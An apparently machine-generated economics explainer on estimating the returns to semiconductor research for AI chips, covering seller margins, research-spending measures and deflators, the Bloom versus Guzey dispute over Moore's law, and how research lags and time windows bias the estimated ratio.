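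Price-performance is meant to measure technology, but a chip's price includes the seller's margin as well as the cost of production. A constant margin doesn't affect the growth rate. If NVIDIA always charged four times what a chip cost to make, speed per dollar of price would grow exactly as fast as speed per dollar of cost. But price-performance understates technical progress when the margin rises and overstates it when the margin falls.

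Flamm describes the link between production cost and price as a pass-through rate, which is how much the price changes when the cost changes by a dollar. With perfect competition and constant returns to scale, the rate is 1, so buyers get the whole saving. With only a few sellers, it can be higher or lower.

Memory chip prices can diverge widely from progress in the technology. Flamm reports that the price of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, fell by 43% a year from 1980 to 1985, 17% a year from 1990 to 1995, and 46% a year in the late 1990s. Between the first and last of these periods, trade disputes between the United States, Europe and the Asian producers pushed prices up. Chip makers kept introducing new manufacturing generations about every three years until the mid-1990s. Yet with research growing at 7%, these price declines would give an r of 8.1, then 2.7, then 8.9.

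Economists tracking chip prices also have to account for changes in quality, and Flamm uses two methods. A matched-model index follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next, so quality cannot change. A hedonic index uses statistical estimates of how much buyers pay for each feature, such as processor speed or the number of cores, to calculate how the price of a chip with fixed features changed. Both methods correct for quality, but the prices still include the seller's margin.

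The official US price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. Converted to logs, these declines give r values of 9.9, 1.6 and 0.4. Flamm built separate indexes from Intel's price lists and found a similar slowdown.

One earlier study found no slowdown. Flamm attributes that result to chip features missing from the study's statistical model, and uses a simulation to show how large such an error can be. In the simulated market, the price of a chip with fixed features fell by $10, but a model that included only the chip's speed, and left out other features that affect its cost, estimated a fall of $75.

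Intel reported that its cost per transistor fell by 22% a year between 2012 and 2014, while the official price index barely moved. Perhaps Intel kept most of the saving as margin, or perhaps costs fell less than it reported. Samsung, which makes chips for other companies, said its cost per transistor rose in the same manufacturing generation. Prices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and an r calculated from them could be far too low if Intel did keep the saving.

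Margins affect Epoch AI's current series too. For NVIDIA's chips, Epoch AI uses the price customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for their chips it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their price-performance look higher than it would be for an outside buyer. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the price-performance of NVIDIA's GB300 by this measure, partly because the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's margin.

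A shift in spending towards Google's and Amazon's chips would therefore raise measured progress without any new technology. This has not happened so far. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that price-performance rose 2.8-fold between early 2023 and late 2025 for the main NVIDIA chips, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

Changes in the price of a single chip are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, its price-performance rose by a quarter, although the chip was the same. Over longer periods, a change in margin could matter as much as a change in which chips are counted. If a seller's margin rose from 60% to 75% of the price over ten years, the price would rise by 60% relative to production cost. That would lower yearly growth in price-performance by almost 5 percentage points and r by about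 0.7.

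## Measuring research effort and choosing deflators

Economists who estimate chip research from company accounts have to decide which companies to include, how much of each company's research concerned chips, and how to convert the dollars of different years into a constant unit of effort. Small differences in the estimated growth of research can change r substantially, because research grows much more slowly than the technology. If output grows by 35% a year, r is 7 when research input grows by 5% a year and 4.4 when it grows by 8%.

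### The series behind the 18-fold rise

Bloom and colleagues took most of their figures for research spending from Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. Their firms include Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as older firms that are now little known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Without these older firms the series would start far too low, since Intel, founded in 1968, accounted for only 0.4% of their 1971 total.

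Many of these firms also sold a lot besides chips, and their accounts do not separate chip research from other research. For each such firm, Bloom and colleagues estimated spending on chip research by multiplying total research spending by the share of the firm's US patents in H01L, the patent class for semiconductors.

The result depends on which firms' research spending is scaled by their patent share. Bloom and colleagues' broad measures scale it only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, and count everything that specialised chip firms spent. Their narrow measures scale it for every firm. The share of Intel's patents in the semiconductor class fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so a narrow measure counts most of Intel's early research but little of its later research. With a narrow measure, research effort rises 8-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of 18-fold, or 4.8% a year, which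 gives an r of 7.3.

Patents on how a processor organises its calculations usually fall in computing classes, so the narrow measure leaves out much of Intel's work on processor design. This omission is reasonable if output means transistors per chip, which depends mostly on manufacturing, but less so if output means price-performance, which better designs also raise.

In another variant, Bloom and colleagues halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms that mainly make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars, because even these firms' semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law. Input growth rose to 5.6% a year in the narrow version and was 7.6% in the broad one. Halving a group's weight raises the growth rate of the total only if the group's share has shrunk, so these firms must have made up a larger part of chip research in 1971 than in 2014.

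Counting Intel alone, even with the patent adjustment, gives a 347-fold rise in research effort, or 13.6% a year, and an r of 2.6. Intel was a tiny company in 1971, so its research grew much faster than the industry's. Erdil and colleagues warn that in any young field, narrow inputs often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A narrower measure can therefore raise or lower r. Here, counting fewer firms lowered it, while counting a smaller part of each firm's research raised it.

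Company accounts also leave out research that governments pay for. *Sparking Innovation* (2020), a report by the American chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, puts federal spending on semiconductor research at more than double private spending around 1980. By 2019, private spending was nearly $40 billion, 23 times the federal $1.7 billion. Total American research must therefore have grown more slowly than company research, by about 2.7 percentage points a year. If the same gap applied to Bloom and colleagues' series, input growth would be about 4.1% a year and r about 8.5. The right correction is probably smaller, because their series covers firms worldwide and some of the federal money must have gone to military electronics that did little for commercial chips.

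### Industry totals and NVIDIA's own research

More recent figures show how much broad and narrow measures of research input can differ. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), chip firms headquartered in the United States spent $70.0 billion on research in 2024. Their spending had grown by a compound 7.5% a year since 2001, or 7.2% in logs. If skilled wages rose by 3% a year over that time, which is only a round figure, research effort grew by 4.2% a year. With output growth held at 35%, r is 8.3. It would be 6.7 if wages had grown by 2% a year and 10.8 if they had grown by 4%.

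This total includes designers such as NVIDIA, memory makers such as Micron, and Intel, which manufactures its own chips. It leaves out Samsung, TSMC and ASML because they are based outside the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association also gives each country's share of world chip sales and the share of sales that the country's firms spend on research. Multiplying these shares by world sales suggests that chip firms outside the United States spent roughly $32 billion on research in 2024, a bit under a third of the world total. Even if their spending had grown 2 percentage points a year faster than that of American firms, the world total would have grown only about half a point a year faster than American spending.

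That estimate still omits contract manufacturers such as TSMC, toolmakers such as ASML, and suppliers of chip-design software, because none of them earns its money mainly by selling its own chips. A measure of all the research that improves AI chips would include them. If their research grew faster than the chip firms' research, the r of 8.3 is too high.

Counting factory building as research would raise the estimate of r. American chip firms' combined spending on research, buildings and equipment grew by 6.4% a year, more slowly than research spending alone, and using it would give an r of about 11. Estimates of r normally exclude factory building, although engineers also learn from building and running new production lines.

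NVIDIA's research spending has grown far faster. The shares of revenue in its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) imply a rise from about $8.7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024 to about $18.6 billion two years later. That is 38% a year in logs, or 35% after subtracting the same 3% for wages, and r is 1.0. Spending has since accelerated. NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives research costs of $6.3 billion for the three months to 26 April 2026, up 46% in logs from $4.0 billion a year earlier.

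| Research input | Years | Growth after dividing by wages, per year | r if output grows 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, main series | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Bloom and colleagues, narrow | 1971–2014 | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Bloom and colleagues, narrow, conglomerates halved | 1971–2014 | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Bloom and colleagues, broad, conglomerates halved | 1971–2014 | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Bloom and colleagues, Intel only | 1971–2014 | 13.6% | 2.6 |
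| American chip firms | 2001–2024 | 4.2%, assuming 3% wage growth | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA | 2024–2026 | 35%, assuming 3% wage growth | 1.0 |

NVIDIA's r of 1.0 is not a sensible estimate of the returns to chip research, because its chips also improved through research by TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, and two years of a boom are too short for a method that assumes steady growth. It does suggest that a series ending in 2014 understates how fast the industry's research input is growing now. NVIDIA accounted for nearly a fifth of American chip research in 2024. If every other American firm had kept to the long-run growth rate of 7.5%, NVIDIA's growth over the following year would have brought growth in the total to about 13% in logs, or 10% after adjusting for wages. With the same output growth, r would be 3.4.

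### Matching the input to the output

A good measure of research effort covers the research that produced the measured output and little else. Bloom and colleagues could not always build such a measure. They considered using the falling price of light as a case, but did not know how to add up the research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed to the fall.

Whether to count toolmakers' research depends on the output being measured. Besides transistor counts, Bloom and colleagues studied the productivity of American chip manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour, machines and materials used. This measure already treats machines as an input, so the research that improved them belongs to the industry that sells them. Yet if chip makers pay less for a machine than its improvements are worth, some of the gain appears as higher productivity in chip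 making. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculated the result both with and without toolmakers. The case for including toolmakers is stronger when the output is price-performance, because better machines make chips cheaper even if the productivity gain is attributed to the toolmakers.

Discoveries in other fields also improve chips. Bloom and colleagues give the example of one in an unrelated branch of materials science. Such spillovers make chip researchers look more productive than they are. This does not undermine their conclusion that research productivity has fallen, but it affects r. If spillovers have been growing, chip research alone achieved less than the estimate implies, so r is overestimated.

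Computers raise the same problem, because engineers use them to design chips. Faster chips may have sped up chip research for decades, but the series reflects this only as money spent on computers.

Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the input series with which the idea production function best fits the output. But they find that no series often fits significantly better than assuming that research has no effect, so the choice usually rests on judgement.

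### Consumer prices, wages and research prices

Research spending in current dollars overstates the growth of effort, since a dollar bought much more in 1971 than in 2014. A deflator corrects for this, but what the corrected figures measure depends on the deflator.

Dividing research spending by consumer prices or another general price index shows how many goods and services society gave up for research. Dividing it by skilled wages gives the number of effective researchers. The two measures diverge over time because wages usually rise faster than prices.

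Bloom and colleagues deflated research spending by wages because they were testing Romer's claim that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. In an economy with a constant population that spends a constant share of its income on research, the same number of people do research each year, and Romer's theory predicts steady growth. But incomes rise, so research spending rises too, even after inflation. Dividing growth by price-adjusted spending would make research appear to be getting less productive, even though discoveries had not become harder to make. Dividing spending by wages removes the effect of rising incomes.

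The resulting number of effective researchers differs from a headcount, as an OECD publication points out, because research money also pays for equipment and materials. Still, Bloom and colleagues found that it grew at a very similar rate to the number of full-time researchers in the American economy as a whole. They give no such comparison for chips.

Output also needs a deflator when its measure involves a price. Suppose that computing speed per current dollar grows by 35% a year in logs, nominal research spending by 11%, consumer prices by 3% and skilled wages by 4.5%. Computing speed per constant dollar then grows by 35 + 3 = 38%, because a constant dollar equals 3% more current dollars each year. Research effort grows by 11 − 3 = 8% if measured in constant dollars and by 11 − 4.5 = 6.5% if measured in effective researchers.

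| | Nominal research spending, 11% | Spending divided by consumer prices, 8% | Spending divided by skilled wages, 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per current dollar, 35% | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Output per constant dollar, 38% | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Using current dollars for both series gives an r of 3.2. Inflation does not cancel out, because r is a ratio of growth rates, and correcting for inflation raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Most of the effect comes from the denominator, which is smaller. Correcting for 3% inflation raises output growth from 35% to 38%, which alone raises r by 9%. It also lowers input growth from 11% to 8%, which alone raises r by 38%.

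A transistor count contains no price, so only the input needs a deflator, and the figures above would give 5.4. Dividing research spending by a chip price index would be a mistake, because the index measures output. It would also be a mistake to add inflation to a price-performance series that already adjusts for it, such as Epoch AI's 49% a year.

Wages can also deflate the output. In the example, computing speed per hour of skilled pay would grow by 39.5% a year, and r would be 6.1. This deflator is suited to studying when it becomes cheaper to replace a skilled worker with a chip. Price-performance is usually meant to measure how much computing people get for the other goods they give up, and consumer prices are the better deflator for that.

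The two deflated estimates, 4.8 and 5.8, are both valid and come from the same data. The first measures returns to real research spending and the second measures returns to effective researchers. A forecaster who estimates r with one input and applies it to the other will make errors. For example, multiplying 5.8 by the 8% growth in real spending predicts that price-performance will grow by 47% a year, but it grew by only 38% a year in the data used to estimate the 5.8.

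A research price index would, in principle, be better than either deflator, because it averages the prices of everything that laboratories buy, weighted by their shares of spending. If pay takes 60% of the budget and rises by 4.5% a year, and the prices of equipment and materials rise by 3%, the index rises by 3.9%. Research then grows by 7.1%, and r is 5.4. The index requires accurate equipment prices, which are harder to measure than wages.

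### Scarce engineers and costly equipment

Dividing by the average pay of graduates assumes that chip engineers' pay rises at the same rate. It may rise faster, because an industry that expands its research 18-fold has to attract engineers from other work. Erdil and colleagues note that once spending is large, doubling it less than doubles research, because it pushes up researchers' pay. Ignoring this effect makes r too low. If chip engineers' pay rose a percentage point a year faster than graduates' pay in the worked example, effort would have grown by 5.5% a year instead of 6.5%, and r would be 6.9 instead of 5.8.

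Falling average ability creates the same bias. A small field can choose the people best suited to it, but as it grows it hires people who are on average less productive at research. Ekerdt and Wu (2023), whom Erdil and colleagues cite on this point, argue that dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for the gap between marginal and average researchers. If average ability falls by 1% a year and pay does not reflect this, true effort grows one percentage point more slowly than the measured series, and r again rises to 6.9.

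Bloom and colleagues believe that their method already allows for much of this, because weaker researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to spending and to the count of effective researchers. But they acknowledge that as more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented, so average graduate pay may rise more slowly than the pay of someone with constant ability. That is why they tried the faster-growing wage series that put r at 6.0 and 6.3.

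The correction works only if pay reflects ability. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 essay, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that researchers' pay varies far less than their results. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer in 1976, when the average male graduate earned about $20,500. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, founded a laboratory in 1956 where his own salary was the highest and only five times the lowest. These are anecdotes about a few famous people, but they make it doubtful that spending falls in proportion to ability when ordinary engineers replace a brilliant one.

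Equipment prices can bias the estimate of r in either direction. If the machines that chip researchers use rise in price faster than wages, deflating by wages overstates the growth of research effort, and the estimate of r is too low. Suppose that equipment takes 40% of the budget in the worked example and its price rises by 8% a year. The research price index then rises by 5.9%, effort grows by 5.1%, and r is 7.5.

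Computing has become rapidly cheaper, which slows the rise in the cost of research. According to NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* (2026), the company had $27.0 billion of multi-year agreements for cloud computing to support its research and development, more than it spent on all research that year. If just a tenth of a research budget goes to computing, and each dollar buys 35% more of it every year, while the rest of the budget follows wages, the cost of research rises by only about 0.6% a year. Effort then grows by about 10.4% a year, and r is only 3.6. A wage deflator misses this growth because it treats every dollar spent on computers as buying engineers' time. An idea production function with separate terms for people and computing would avoid the problem.

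Some research effort may also go into replacing a rival's product without advancing the technology much. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used American census data on manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's productivity rises with its accumulated research. They found that the return on an extra dollar of research had roughly doubled since the 1970s, which seems to contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity was falling in almost every field. Ando and colleagues' explanation is that firms have become better at finding useful ideas, but that these ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

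The two findings are compatible because they concern different returns. A firm that takes customers from a rival earns a high return on its research, even if the best chip on the market is only slightly better than before. Ando and colleagues studied manufacturing as a whole, so their result is only indirect evidence about chips. If a growing share of chip research has gone to this kind of competition, the effort that advances the technology has grown more slowly than total spending, and an r for that effort alone would be higher than 5.

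### The dispute over the Moore's law series

Guzey and colleagues also attacked the 18-fold figure directly. They showed how four assumptions, which they considered plausible, could shrink it to nothing.

They began by leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues' own narrow measure does, which reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold. Next, they supposed that the number of other uses for semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, had doubled, so only half of the remaining research in 2014 concerned transistor density. That leaves a 4-fold rise. They then supposed that the typical chip researcher had slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the most talented people moved into software. Drawing on studies that followed mathematically gifted children into adulthood, they estimated that this would cut ideas per person to a quarter, which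 cancels the remaining 4-fold rise. Finally, they supposed that the firms had become old and bureaucratic, making it twice as hard to get ideas into production. On these assumptions, the number of researchers that Moore's law requires has halved since 1971.

Each step has a large effect on r. An 8-fold rise in research effort gives an r of 7.3, and a 4-fold rise gives 10.9. If effort stayed constant, the growth ratio is infinite, because the technology grew without any growth in research. If effort fell, the ratio is negative, which has no sensible interpretation.

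Guzey and colleagues called the calculation hypothetical and said they thought it extremely unlikely that the required number of researchers had stayed constant. They wanted to show that the estimate is fragile. In their reply, which the essay reproduces, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. They did not address the four steps one by one.

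The reply is convincing on the question Bloom and colleagues set out to answer, whether steady growth requires more and more researchers, because a 4-fold rise in effort would prove their point as well as an 18-fold one. It does not settle the value of r, which depends on the size of the rise. A critic who accepts that chip ideas are getting harder to find can still believe that r is 7 or 10.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven. The first step rests on patent data and applies best when output is measured by transistor density. The second is a guess, with some support from a letter attached to the essay, in which an anonymous employee of two of the firms in the series writes that much of the industry works on sensors, power supplies and radio chips, for which density hardly matters. Bloom and colleagues halved some firms' weights, but this does not test the guess because they applied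 the same weight in every year, whereas Guzey and colleagues suggest that the relevant share of research has fallen.

The estimated fall in talent depends on a small change in percentile and on the assumption that childhood test scores predict how many ideas an engineer will have. Guzey and colleagues support the estimate with starting salaries for software engineers, which in 2021 were about $187,000 at Google and $102,000 at Intel. The gap suggests that chip firms no longer hire the most sought-after graduates, but it does not show how much their engineers' ability has declined. The assumption about ageing firms is different, because if bureaucracy halves what researchers achieve, the firms need twice as many of them and the series has counted their effort correctly. Research would then be less productive because of bureaucracy, which a new firm might avoid, and not because ideas are harder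 to find.

Guzey and colleagues also object to counting firms that design chips but do not manufacture them. They calculate that Qualcomm, Broadcom and NVIDIA account for about 102,000 effective researchers in the broad series in 2014, and they question how these firms contributed to Moore's law. The objection is strong for transistor density, since companies such as TSMC, Intel and ASML do most of the work of increasing it, but weak for price-performance, because NVIDIA's designers developed the 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. An r for AI chips should therefore include their research.

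A last criticism is that Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues point out that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 instead of falling 18-fold. The choice of definition affects whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it does not change r, because a β of about 0.2 already allows each researcher's percentage gain to fall while the number of transistors added rises.

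## Time windows and research lags

The growth ratio equals r only on a balanced growth path, and chip research does not always grow steadily. NVIDIA's research effort has recently grown about five times as fast as the industry's did between 1971 and 2014. Progress takes years or decades to respond fully to a change in research growth, so the measured ratio depends on the years it covers, as well as on how long research takes to reach the chips on sale.

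### How quickly growth settles

Let g* stand for the balanced growth rate, which is r times the growth rate of research. Rearranging the growth equation gives

rate of change of ln gA = β × (g* − gA)

When gA is near g*, the gap between them therefore closes at a proportional rate of β × g* a year, which equals λ × gI. With λ = 1, the gap halves in about ten years if research grows at 7% a year, as in the earlier example, and in three and a half years if it grows at 20%.

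The gap closes more slowly when λ is low. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets λ at 0.14 for hardware research. This is based on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. *GATE* multiplies that estimate by 0.35 because extra research money brings a smaller proportional increase in research labour. A chess program is weak evidence about chip factories, but a low λ would make a large difference. If research grows at 7% a year, the gap takes 25 years to halve with a λ of 0.4 and about 70 years with a λ of 0.14.

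Bloom and colleagues' chip series covers 43 years. In that time a gap shrinks to about 5% of its original size if λ is 1, but only to 30% if λ is 0.4 and to 66% if λ is 0.14. Fairly steady growth is therefore poor evidence of balance when λ is low. If λ were 0.14 and the true r were 10, transistor growth would have risen only from 35% a year in 1971 to 42% in 2014, which is easy to mistake for a constant rate in noisy data. The growth ratio would have been 5.5. Erdil and colleagues warn that the ratio can mislead when λ is small, and slow convergence is one reason.

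### A jump in research growth

Suppose r is 5, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and research has grown at 7% a year for long enough that price-performance grows at a steady 35% a year. Research growth then jumps to 20% a year and stays there. The balanced growth rate is now 100% a year, a doubling every eight months, but price-performance growth approaches that rate slowly.

| Years since the jump | Output growth in that year | Average output growth since the jump | Measured ratio |
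|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 47% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 80% | 59% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 97% | 75% | 3.7 |
| 40 | 100% | 87% | 4.3 |

Progress responds slowly because a higher growth rate raises the amount of research only gradually. After one year of 20% growth, there is only 14% more research than at 7% growth, so progress can be only a little faster. After five years there is almost twice as much research, but the technology is also further ahead, which makes each improvement harder to find.

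The first five years after the jump give an estimate of 2.4 for r, and the first ten give 2.9. Even a forty-year window gives only 4.3, because it still includes the slow early years. The second decade alone gives 4.5, so excluding the early years improves the estimate more than lengthening the window does.

When research growth slows, the ratio overstates r. Research at American chip firms grew by about 4.2% a year between 2001 and 2024, assuming skilled wages rose by 3% a year. If research growth had dropped from 7% to that rate in 2001, a true r of 5 would have produced a ratio of 6.8 over those 23 years. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of graphics processors grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2021, and dividing that by 4.2% gives 6.7. The match is partly luck, since the two series cover different firms and years, but it shows that a ratio well above 5 can be compatible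 with an r of 5.

A one-off rise in the amount of research can push the estimate of r above or below its true value, depending on when the window starts. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) analyses a semi-endogenous model in which greater research intensity raises the long-run level of technology and may have large temporary effects, but leaves long-run growth unchanged. Suppose that the true r is 5 and that chip firms double their research staff overnight, after which the staff grows by 7% a year as before. Growth in price-performance jumps from 35% to 70% a year and then falls back towards 35%, averaging 55% over ten years. In a ten-year window that starts just after the doubling, research grows by 7% a year and the ratio of the two growth rates is 7.9. If the window starts just before the doubling, research growth includes it and averages 13.9% a year, so the ratio is 4.0.

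### Windows that cover the AI boom

The AI spending boom looks like a jump in research growth, so windows that begin around 2023 probably make r look too low. If r had stayed at 5 and research growth had jumped from 7% to 35%, the ratio over the first two years would have been only 1.3. So the r of 1.0 calculated from NVIDIA's own research doesn't necessarily mean that returns collapsed.

The same explanation could account for the r of 3.4 for all American chip research. That estimate assumes that NVIDIA's expansion has raised research growth to about 10% a year. If the true r were 5, a rise in research growth from 7% to 10% would produce a measured r of 3.6 over the first two years, so 3.4 is hardly any evidence that chip research has become less productive.

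If forecasters know λ, they can correct for an unbalanced window. Erdil and colleagues give a formula that uses the level of the technology at three dates and the research done between them, and does not assume steady growth. In the example of the jump to 20%, suppose a forecaster has data for the five years on either side of the jump. With λ = 1, research (the sum of I^λ) over the ten years is 3.04 times that over the first five. Only a β of 0.2 is consistent with both this ratio and the growth in price-performance, so the formula recovers the true r of 5. If the forecaster wrongly sets λ to 0.5, the same data give an r of about 20. The plain ratio of the two growth rates is biased, but it doesn't depend on a guess about λ.

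### If progress does not speed up

Price-performance growth may also fail to speed up at all after research growth does. Suppose that research growth jumps from 7% to 20% and price-performance still grows by 35% a year five years later. The ratio is then 1.75. One explanation is that returns have fallen, with β rising from 0.2 to 0.57, perhaps because chip makers are running into physical limits. The other is that returns are unchanged and the new research has not yet reached the market. If research keeps growing at 20%, the first explanation implies that price-performance growth will stay at 35%, while the second implies that it will rise towards 100%.

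A low λ can look much like a lag. If λ is 0.14 and β is 0.028, r is still 5, but extra research has such a weak immediate effect that growth rises only from 35% to 38% in five years.

| Explanation | Growth after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5, λ = 1, no lag | 59% | 80% | 97% |
| r = 5, λ = 1, five-year lag | 35% | 59% | 92% |
| r = 5, λ = 0.14, no lag | 38% | 42% | 49% |
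| r falls to 1.75 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A longer series would distinguish a lag from a fall in returns, because growth rises once a lag ends but never rises after a fall in returns. With a five-year lag, growth starts rising in the sixth year and reaches 59% by the tenth. Distinguishing a fall in returns from a low λ would take much longer, because the growth rates in those two cases differ by only 7 percentage points after ten years.

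Other data could give an answer sooner. Chip companies know when each project began, what it cost each year and when its chips first went on sale, so their records would show the lag directly. Test chips would also help. If they began to improve faster soon after spending rose, but the chips on sale did not, the research would be working and the delay would be in production. Researchers could also compare kinds of research with different lags. Gains from better processor designs should appear before gains from new manufacturing equipment, so a rise in the design gains alone would point to a lag.

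Recent price data are too noisy to distinguish no lag from a lag of three years or more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in price-performance since 2023 is 31% to 51% a year in logs. If research growth jumped to 20%, price-performance would grow by an average of 42% a year over the first three years with no lag, and by 35% with a lag of three years or more. Both figures are inside the interval.

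### How a lag changes the ratio

A lag has no effect on r if research has always grown at a constant rate. For example, if chips on sale today depend on research from five years ago and research grows at 7% a year, the relevant research is 30% smaller than today's but also grows at 7% a year. The difference in size changes only θ, which drops out of the ratio.

A lag matters when the growth rate of research changes, because it changes which years of research are matched with which years of progress. For example, an industry's research might grow by 4% a year for ten years and then by 12% a year for the next ten, while its technology improves by 30% a year during the second decade.

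| Lag between research and products | Average growth of the matching research | r from the second decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 10.4% | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 8% | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 4% | 7.5 |

With a five-year lag, the products of the second decade came from research done in the last five years of slow research growth and the first five years of fast growth, when growth averaged 8%. With a ten-year lag, they all came from research done in the slow decade. The estimate of r triples from the first row to the last, although the data are the same. If research growth had instead slowed from 12% to 4%, r would fall from 7.5 with no lag to 2.5 with a ten-year lag.

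This problem affects short windows more, because a given lag replaces a larger share of their research data. In Bloom and colleagues' 43-year window, a five-year lag would replace research growth from 2009 to 2014 with research growth from 1966 to 1971. Even if those two periods differed by 6 percentage points a year, average research growth would change by only 0.7 points, and r would move from 5.1 to about 4.7 or 5.7. In a two-year window, a two-year lag replaces all the research data. Most of the improvement in chips sold between 2023 and 2025 may come from research done before the boom. If that research was still growing at 7% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of 40% annual growth in price-performance gives an r of 5.7, whereas using 10% research growth would give 4.0.

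### How long chip research takes to reach the market

The lag differs widely between kinds of chip research. Designing an advanced processor has usually taken several years. Chen predicts in the blog post *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that many of these projects will take only six to nine months, partly because engineers will get test chips back within days instead of months. If this forecast proves right, future design research will reach the market much sooner than the research behind the historical estimates of r did.

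Manufacturing research usually takes longer, because each new generation, or process node, needs new equipment and materials as well as new designs. Flamm's three-year interval for nodes up to the mid-1990s is the time between launches, and the research behind each node can take much longer. For example, a company that starts a six-year project every two years launches a node every two years.

Some improvements also need new factories. According to a 2004 report from the US National Academies, a chip factory typically takes one to two years to build. A company that decides to build one when demand jumps cannot begin mass production for a year and a half to two years, by which time demand may be fading. The delay is longer if toolmakers must expand their own factories first.

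Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took far longer than any of these, with more than thirty years between the first demonstration and chips on sale. It prints circuit patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used, so it can draw finer lines. Researchers in Japan made the first images with it in the mid-1980s, ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, and chip makers began mass production with EUV around 2019.

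The lag that matters for r is the average time between spending a dollar on research and selling the improved chip. Thirty years would be too long, because companies did not spend all the money at the start. A four-year project that spends the same amount each year and sells its chips as soon as it ends has an average lag of two years. If building a factory takes another two years, the average lag is four. In the example of research growing at 4% and then 12%, a lag of two to four years puts r between 2.9 and 3.4, compared with 2.5 with no lag.

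### Lags in published estimates

Most published estimates of r for chips ignore lags. Bloom and colleagues compare research effort in each year with a constant 35% annual growth in transistors, so it makes no difference which years of output they use. A lag would change only which years of research they should count, which has little effect over four decades unless research grew at very different rates at the start and end of the period. Erdil and colleagues' version of the equation also links progress to research at the same moment.

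For crops, Bloom and colleagues do allow for a delay. They compare each year's research with the average growth of yields over the following five years, after smoothing out swings caused mostly by the weather. This amounts to an average lag of about two and a half years. For individual companies, they average growth and research over whole decades, leaving out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. A short lag matters little in a ten-year average. With a lag of two years, for example, eight of the ten years of research still affect growth in the same decade.

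Davidson's 2023 forecasting model includes a one-year delay between an improvement in chip technology and its adoption, averaged over improvements that need new factories and those that do not. After that, it can take months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter for the world's total computing power. This production time affects estimates of r only if output is the average price-performance of all chips in use. If output is the price-performance of new chips, they count as soon as they go on sale.

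### Long and short windows

The longest series on the price of computing is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. For each device, Nordhaus measured the number of standard calculations per second and the cost per calculation, including the cost of buying and running the machine. After inflation, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, or 19% a year in logs.

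This average does not describe any one period. Before the Second World War, computing improved by about 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the rate for the economy as a whole. His statistical test puts the break in the trend in 1944, though it could plausibly have come a little earlier or later. The price of a calculation then fell by 37% a year until 1980 and by 64% a year after that. No single value of r fits the whole period, because the machines of 1930 and 1950 worked on different principles and the chip industry did not yet exist.

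Even within the chip era, the rate varies greatly between decades. The table combines Nordhaus's figures with Epoch AI's and holds research growth at 7% a year, so differences in r come only from the window and the machines it covers.

| Source | Years | Log growth in computing per dollar, per year | r if research grows 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Nordhaus | 1985–1995 | 74% | 10.6 |
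| Nordhaus | 1995–2006 | 61% | 8.7 |
| Nordhaus | 1969–2005 | 51% | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 28% | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 40% | 5.7 |

Two neighbouring decades of the same series give r values of 3.1 and 10.6. Research growth could explain the difference only if it was extreme. With r at 5 and λ at 1, research would have had to grow ninefold to raise the growth of computing per dollar from 22% to 74% within ten years. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold increase over 43 years. A more likely cause is that cheap personal computers built around a microprocessor replaced larger machines, which lowered the price of a calculation in ways that chip research only partly explains. Nordhaus left the slow progress of the 1960s and 1970s as an open question.

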